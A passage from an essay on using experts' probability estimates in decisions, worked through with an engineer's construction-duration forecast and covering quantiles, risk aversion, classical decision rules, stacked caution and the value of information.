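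Blame also affects how wide a range an expert states. An engineer learns to state ranges too wide to miss if her client complains about every miss but never about width, and narrow ones if he admires precision and forgets the misses. Most experiments find narrow ranges, but their participants didn't risk blame for a late building, so the results don't show that experts rarely pad their ranges at work.

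A client can detect padding from a long record of an engineer's estimates and outcomes, but if he corrects for it, she can cancel the correction by padding more. He would do better to judge her by her average interval score over many jobs, and to promise not to hold a single overrun against her if she gave it a reasonable probability.

He can also ask her separately for her median and for the duration she is willing to promise. If she says 14 weeks and 22 weeks, the 8-week difference is her safety margin, and they can discuss it openly. If he asks only "How long will it take?", she may give either number, and he won't know which.

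## From stated confidence to a decision

The engineer's median of 14 weeks and her promise of 22 weeks can both be right, because they answer different questions. Which number a client needs depends on what he loses if the job takes longer or shorter than he planned. *Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series* (2018) treats any single-number forecast as a decision in itself, which the forecaster should justify by the costs of being wrong. These are the main cases, with figures from the engineer's original table of probabilities:

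| What the client loses | What he needs from the expert | For the engineer's job |
|---|---|---|
| The same amount for every week the job takes | Mean | 15.2 weeks |
| Three times as much for a week of delay as for a week of slack | 75% quantile | 18 weeks |
| A fixed sum if the job takes more than 20 weeks | Probability of more than 20 weeks | 17.5% |
| Money he can't easily afford to lose | Whole distribution | The full table |

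### When the mean is enough

Suppose that the client uses his own crew, which costs £5,000 a week. If a cost has a fixed part $a$ and grows by $b$ for every week of the duration $T$, then

$$\text{expected cost} = a + b \times \text{mean of } T.$$

Here $a$ is zero and the expected cost is 5,000 × 15.2, or £76,000. Nothing else in the engineer's distribution affects this figure.

The mean is not enough when the cost per week changes during the job. Suppose the client also has to pay a penalty of £10,000 for each week beyond week 20. Putting the mean of 15.2 weeks into the contract's formula gives a penalty of zero. But the engineer's distribution implies an average of 0.575 weeks beyond week 20, and so an average penalty of £5,750.

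### Promising a date

Now suppose the client has to promise a tenant a moving-in date. Each week of delay costs him £3,000 in compensation, and each week the finished building stands empty costs him £1,000.

If he moves the promised date $q$ slightly later, he pays for more slack if the job is done by $q$, which has probability $F(q)$, and saves on compensation if it isn't. The best date is where the two effects balance:

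$$c_{\text{slack}}\,F(q) = c_{\text{delay}}\,\bigl(1 - F(q)\bigr), \qquad \text{so} \qquad F(q) = \frac{c_{\text{delay}}}{c_{\text{delay}} + c_{\text{slack}}}.$$

With these costs $F(q)$ is 3/(3 + 1), or 75%, and he should promise 18 weeks. Other promises cost more on average:

| Date promised | Average delay (weeks) | Average slack (weeks) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 weeks (mode) | 3.7 | 0.5 | £11,600 |
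| 14 weeks (median) | 2.5 | 1.3 | £8,800 |
| 18 weeks (75% quantile) | 1.0 | 3.8 | £6,800 |
| 22 weeks (90% quantile) | 0.3 | 7.1 | £8,000 |
| 28 weeks (worst case) | 0 | 12.8 | £12,800 |

Promising the worst case costs even more than promising the most likely duration, although delays are three times as expensive as slack.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to find the relative harms that would justify choosing a given quantile. Under the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The State project model* (2025), parliament normally gives a large state project a total budget at the 85% quantile of its cost, minus the value of a list of possible cuts. Ignoring the cuts, the 85% quantile is the best choice if a krone of overrun does 5.7 times as much harm as a krone set aside and not needed (0.85/0.15). A government might well accept that ratio, but choosing it requires a judgement about politics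 and public money that no cost engineer can supply.

The client should also tell the engineer which number he wants. If he only asks for a "best" estimate and then grades it by an arbitrary measure, an uninformed forecast can score better than an informed one, as Gneiting (2009) shows in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*. In his simulation, a statistician who knew exactly how a volatile asset behaved forecast its mean every day, and a pessimist forecast 0.05 every day. Over 100,000 forecasts, the pessimist had the smaller average absolute error (0.96 against 0.97), but the statistician did far better on squared error, the measure that suits a mean.

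Percentage error is particularly awkward because it favours low estimates. An overestimate can be wrong by any percentage of the outcome, but an underestimate of a positive quantity can't be wrong by more than 100%. If the client grades the engineer by percentage error, she does best to say 12.8 weeks, more than a week below her median. Gneiting lists three surveys, from 1995 to 2007, in which between 44% and 52% of respondents used this measure to evaluate their organisations' forecasts.

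### What overprecision costs

All of this assumes the stated quantiles are accurate. Suppose the engineer gives a median of 14 weeks and a 90% interval of 12 to 16 weeks for a more routine job. If her distribution is normal, its 75% quantile is 14.8 weeks, which is what the client promises.

Now suppose that her "90%" intervals really contain the truth only half the time, as in many of the experiments described earlier, and that her medians are sound. Then the range from 12 to 16 weeks holds the middle half of the true distribution, and the true 75% quantile is 16 weeks. The true standard deviation is 1.645/0.674, or 2.4, times the one she stated. The chance of keeping the promise is

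$$\Phi\!\left(0.674 \times \frac{0.674}{1.645}\right) = \Phi(0.277) = 61\%,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal curve.

The damage in money depends on how lopsided the costs are:

| Cost of a week of delay | Date he promises | Chance of keeping it | Average cost | Average cost of the best promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £3,000 | 14.8 weeks | 61% | £4,100 | £3,800 |
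| £19,000 | 16 weeks | 75% | £10,800 | £6,100 |

With the milder costs, the client loses only about 9% more than he has to. The engineer's error affects his budget more than his decision, because it leads him to expect a loss of about £1,500 instead of £4,100. When a week of delay costs 19 times as much as a week of slack, he should promise the 95% quantile, and the engineer's error makes his losses 77% larger. Overprecision therefore matters most to clients for whom delay is much more expensive than slack.

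People seem to make this mistake with their own estimates too. In *A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment*, Mannes and Moore (2013) varied the penalties for guessing too high or too low and measured how far people shifted their estimates to the safer side. People shifted less than their actual knowledge justified, and the more confident they felt, the less they shifted.

Operations researchers study the same choice as the newsvendor problem, in which a seller has to order stock before knowing demand. In theory, overprecise sellers order too close to the middle of the demand distribution. *Overconfidence in Newsvendor Orders* (2013) reports two experiments. In the first, overprecision explained almost a third of ordering mistakes. In the second, a technique that reduced overprecision also made orders less biased.

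That leaves about two thirds of the mistakes unexplained. In *Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem with a Known Demand Distribution*, Schweitzer and Cachon (2000) told people the distribution of demand, but their orders still fell between the average demand and the most profitable quantity. So a manager with a perfectly calibrated distribution may still choose badly from it. It's safer to agree on the costs with him and calculate the quantile from them than to show him the distribution and let him pick a date.

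### A client who dislikes risk

The engineer's attitude to risk can distort what she reports, but the client's is a legitimate part of his decision. He can express it as a certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount he considers just as good as the gamble.

Suppose a contractor offers to do the job for a fixed £80,000. The client's own crew would cost £76,000 on average, but the actual cost could be anywhere from £40,000 to £140,000. A client who cares only about the average should use his own crew, but one whose firm would be in trouble if the bill reached £140,000 may prefer the contractor.

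A common way to model this is exponential utility, which has one adjustable number, the risk tolerance $R$. It is roughly the largest sum for which he would accept an even chance of winning $R$ or losing half of $R$. For an uncertain cost $C$, the certainty equivalent is

$$\text{CE} = R \,\ln \text{E}\!\left[e^{C/R}\right] \approx \text{mean} + \frac{\text{variance}}{2R},$$

where E stands for the average over the distribution. The exponential gives extra weight to high costs. With a risk tolerance of £50,000, the engineer's distribution has a certainty equivalent of £82,300 (£81,600 by the approximation), so the client should take the contractor's offer. With a tolerance of £1 million, the certainty equivalent is less than £300 above the mean, and he should use his own crew. A large organisation with many independent projects is usually in that position.

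No single quantile can replace the distribution here. Extending the engineer's last span from 28 weeks to 48, as in the earlier example, would leave her quantiles up to 90% unchanged and add £5,000 to the expected cost. But it would raise the certainty equivalent by more than £23,000, to £105,600. A risk-averse client therefore has the most reason to check whether a different tail would change his choice.

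### Rules that use only the worst and best cases

Some decision rules need no probabilities at all. Sinn (1980) lists the classical ones, which Abraham Wald, Leonid Hurwicz, Jürg Niehans and Leonard Savage proposed around the middle of the last century. Here they are with the engineer's 8 and 28 weeks as the only information about the client's own crew:

- Under maximin, the client picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. His own crew could cost £140,000 and the contractor can't cost more than £80,000, so he hires the contractor.
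- Under Hurwicz's rule, he gives the best outcome a weight $\alpha$ and the worst a weight $1-\alpha$. His own crew scores $40{,}000\,\alpha + 140{,}000\,(1-\alpha)$, which is below £80,000 only if $\alpha$ is above 0.6. Unless he is fairly optimistic, he hires the contractor.
- Under minimax regret, he compares each option with what would have been best in hindsight. If the job takes 8 weeks, hiring the contractor wastes £40,000. If it takes 28, using his own crew wastes £60,000. He hires the contractor because the larger of the two regrets is the one to avoid.

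A client who minimised his expected cost would use his own crew, so the choice of rule matters.

The case for these rules is strongest when nobody can give reliable probabilities, for instance when the engineer has never worked on a similar job. Hurwicz had such situations in mind. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) gives a simplified version of one of his theorems, which derives the focus on extremes from four conditions that look harmless. The client's preferences must be consistent. He must not rank an option below another if it is at least as good in every possible state of the world. His ranking must not depend on which state brings which result, since he has no idea which state is more probable. It must also stay the same if he treats two states as one when each option under comparison gives the same result in both.

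The argument can be followed with three kinds of ground: clay, gravel and rock.

1. Plan A takes 28 weeks on clay and 8 on gravel or rock. Plan B takes 8 weeks on clay and 28 on gravel or rock.
2. Neither plan distinguishes gravel from rock, so the client can treat them as one state. Each plan then has one good state and one bad state, and he must be indifferent between them.
3. So one bad state out of three is no better than two bad states out of three.
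4. A plan that takes 8 weeks in one state, 28 in another and anything in between in the third can't be worse than B or better than A. It must therefore rank equal to both.

Only the best and worst cases are left. A plan that takes 8 weeks on two of the three kinds of ground is clearly better than one that takes 8 weeks on only one, at least if it is never slower than the other plan on the same ground. *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020) acknowledges that all the rules in Hurwicz's class violate this principle, known as dominance, and attributes the problem to looking only at the extremes. I think we should give up the fourth condition. Someone who has probabilities for gravel and rock can merge the two harmlessly by adding their probabilities, but someone without probabilities loses the information that the plan could go wrong in two ways.

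The client could instead give every state the same probability, as Sinn recommends under complete ignorance, but his decision would then depend on how he divides up the states. If his crew needs 8 weeks if there is no rock and 28 if there is, equal probabilities give an average of 18 weeks, or £90,000, and he hires the contractor. If he splits "no rock" into clay and gravel, each still taking 8 weeks, the average falls to 14.7 weeks, or £73,300, and he uses his own crew.

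Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, proves that no rule can be unaffected by splitting a state in two and also satisfy four other plausible conditions, one of which is dominance. Maximin and Hurwicz's rule escape the splitting problem only by violating dominance. Minimax regret violates dominance too, as well as the condition that adding an option must not change how the client ranks the others. Suppose a second contractor offers to charge £15,000 if the job turns out to be an 8-week one and £200,000 if it is a 28-week one. The client's largest possible regret from hiring the first contractor rises from £40,000 to £65,000, while the largest from using his own crew stays at £60,000. Under minimax regret, he should therefore switch to his own crew, even though he rejects the second contractor's offer.

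Another weakness of maximin is that evidence may never change its answer. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) studies choices between policies when even unlimited data could not settle which is better. In that setting, maximin preserves the status quo whatever the data show. Minimax regret does not have such a simple bias against change. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) recommends it for elected politicians, who may have to justify a decision after they know how it turned out.

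For a client who relies on an expert, though, the most serious objection is that all these rules depend on what the expert means by "worst". If the engineer keeps 8 weeks as her best case, minimax regret favours the contractor when her worst case is above 24 weeks and the client's own crew when it is below. Her 90% quantile is 22 weeks and her 95% quantile is 25. The rule therefore favours the crew if she ignores anything less likely than 1 in 10, and the contractor if she ignores only what is less likely than 1 in 20. She may never have thought about which cutoff she uses, so a client who avoided probabilities because he didn't trust them still bases his decision on an unstated one.

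If he distrusts the engineer's probabilities, a better option is to ask how wrong they would have to be to change his decision. His own crew is cheaper on average as long as the mean duration is below 16 weeks. The engineer's quartiles and limits put the mean between 12.9 and 17.9 weeks, so they don't settle the choice on their own, but he can now discuss with her whether the mean is below 16 weeks. I would keep maximin for cases where the worst outcome is ruinous and avoiding it costs little.

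### Caution counted several times

The client chose the 75% quantile because delays are expensive, so his promise of 18 weeks already includes his caution. In a real organisation, several people may each add caution to the same number without telling one another.

Suppose the client asks for a 75% quantile. The engineer believes it is 18 weeks but says 22, because she expects to be blamed if the job is late. An analyst knows that the engineer's past ranges were too narrow, so he multiplies the distance between her median of 14 weeks and her stated 22 by 1.59, the factor calculated earlier from such a record. That gives 26.7 weeks. A manager who likes to plan for the worst adds 20%, and the client promises the tenant 32 weeks. On the engineer's own distribution the job can't take that long, and the promise costs £16,800 on average instead of £6,800.

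Each of them acted sensibly given what they knew, but only the analyst was correcting a belief. If the engineer's ranges really are too narrow, the right promise is 14 + 4 × 1.59, or 20.4 weeks. The other additions were made out of caution, which the 75% already covered. The errors can cancel out if a padded estimate comes from an overprecise expert, but nobody could tell that from the final number.

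The remedy is to record beliefs and caution separately. Before anyone calculates a date, the engineer records her quantiles, the analyst records the correction and the evidence for it, and the client records what delay and slack cost him. If the tenant later agrees to compensation of £1,000 a week, the client can move his promise from 20.4 weeks to 14 without consulting the engineer. When the job is finished, he can also compare the outcome with what she believed, which he can't do with a figure of 32 weeks that four people produced together.

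Some governments work roughly this way. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance requires an estimate of the base cost with no allowance for risk. A separate risk analysis then provides two budgets. The agency carrying out the project normally gets a target at the 50% quantile, while parliament's ceiling is close to the 85% quantile. If the engineer's estimate in weeks were a budget, the agency's target would be 14 and parliament's ceiling would be about 20.7.

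The US space agency NASA also keeps its reserves separate. According to GAO's *NASA* (2026), a review by the US Government Accountability Office, a project manager controls one reserve of money and time, and headquarters may hold another. GAO's *National Aeronautics and Space Administration’s Schedule Management Handbook* gives the usual standard as a 70% chance of meeting both the budget and the schedule, and any lower level needs a written justification. The reserves can still be too small. NASA's major projects in development have overrun by nearly $4.7 billion in total, almost three quarters of it on the Orion crew capsule. But because the reserves are on record, auditors can see what the agency promised and by how much it missed.

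### What more information is worth

The client could also pay to learn more before he chooses, and a stated distribution lets him calculate how much that information would be worth.

Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 20% chance of rock under the site. The client's own crew would take 22 weeks and cost £110,000 on average if there is rock, or 13.5 weeks and £67,500 if there isn't. The overall average is still 15.2 weeks and £76,000, so without further information the client uses his own crew and turns down the contractor's £80,000 offer.

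A borehole would show whether there is rock. If there is, he can hire the contractor and save £30,000, provided that the offer still stands. If there isn't, he uses his own crew as planned. His expected cost with the borehole is

$$0.8 \times 67{,}500 + 0.2 \times 80{,}000 = £70{,}000,$$

which is £6,000 less than without it. He should pay up to £6,000 for a borehole that is always right. If it misses a quarter of the rock but never gives a false alarm, it is worth £4,500.

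The general formula compares the lowest expected cost he can achieve now with the one he expects to achieve after learning the result $I$:

$$\text{value of information} = \min_a \text{E}[C_a] \;-\; \text{E}\!\left[\min_a \text{E}[C_a \mid I]\right],$$

where $C_a$ is the cost of option $a$.

A point estimate can't show any of this. If the engineer had said only "15.2 weeks", the client's own crew would have looked £4,000 cheaper than the contractor, and he would have had no reason to drill. Information can be worthless even when the range is wide. If the contractor charged £120,000, the client would use his own crew whether or not there was rock, so he would gain nothing from the borehole.

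Health services face the same choice when they decide whether to pay for a new treatment now or wait for another trial. In *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Healthcare Decision Making*, Bojke, Soares and colleagues (2021) say that one reason to put numbers on experts' uncertainty is to estimate the value of further evidence. They cite a review which found that 23 out of 25 company submissions to NICE, the body that assesses treatments for England's health service, relied on expert judgement.

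If the client could learn the exact duration in advance, he would hire the contractor whenever it was above 16 weeks and, under the engineer's distribution, would save £8,100 on average. No investigation can be worth more than that for this decision. If the engineer were overprecise and stated a distribution with the same mean but half the spread, this limit would appear to be £3,400, and the client would refuse to pay £5,000 for a reliable borehole that was worth £6,000.
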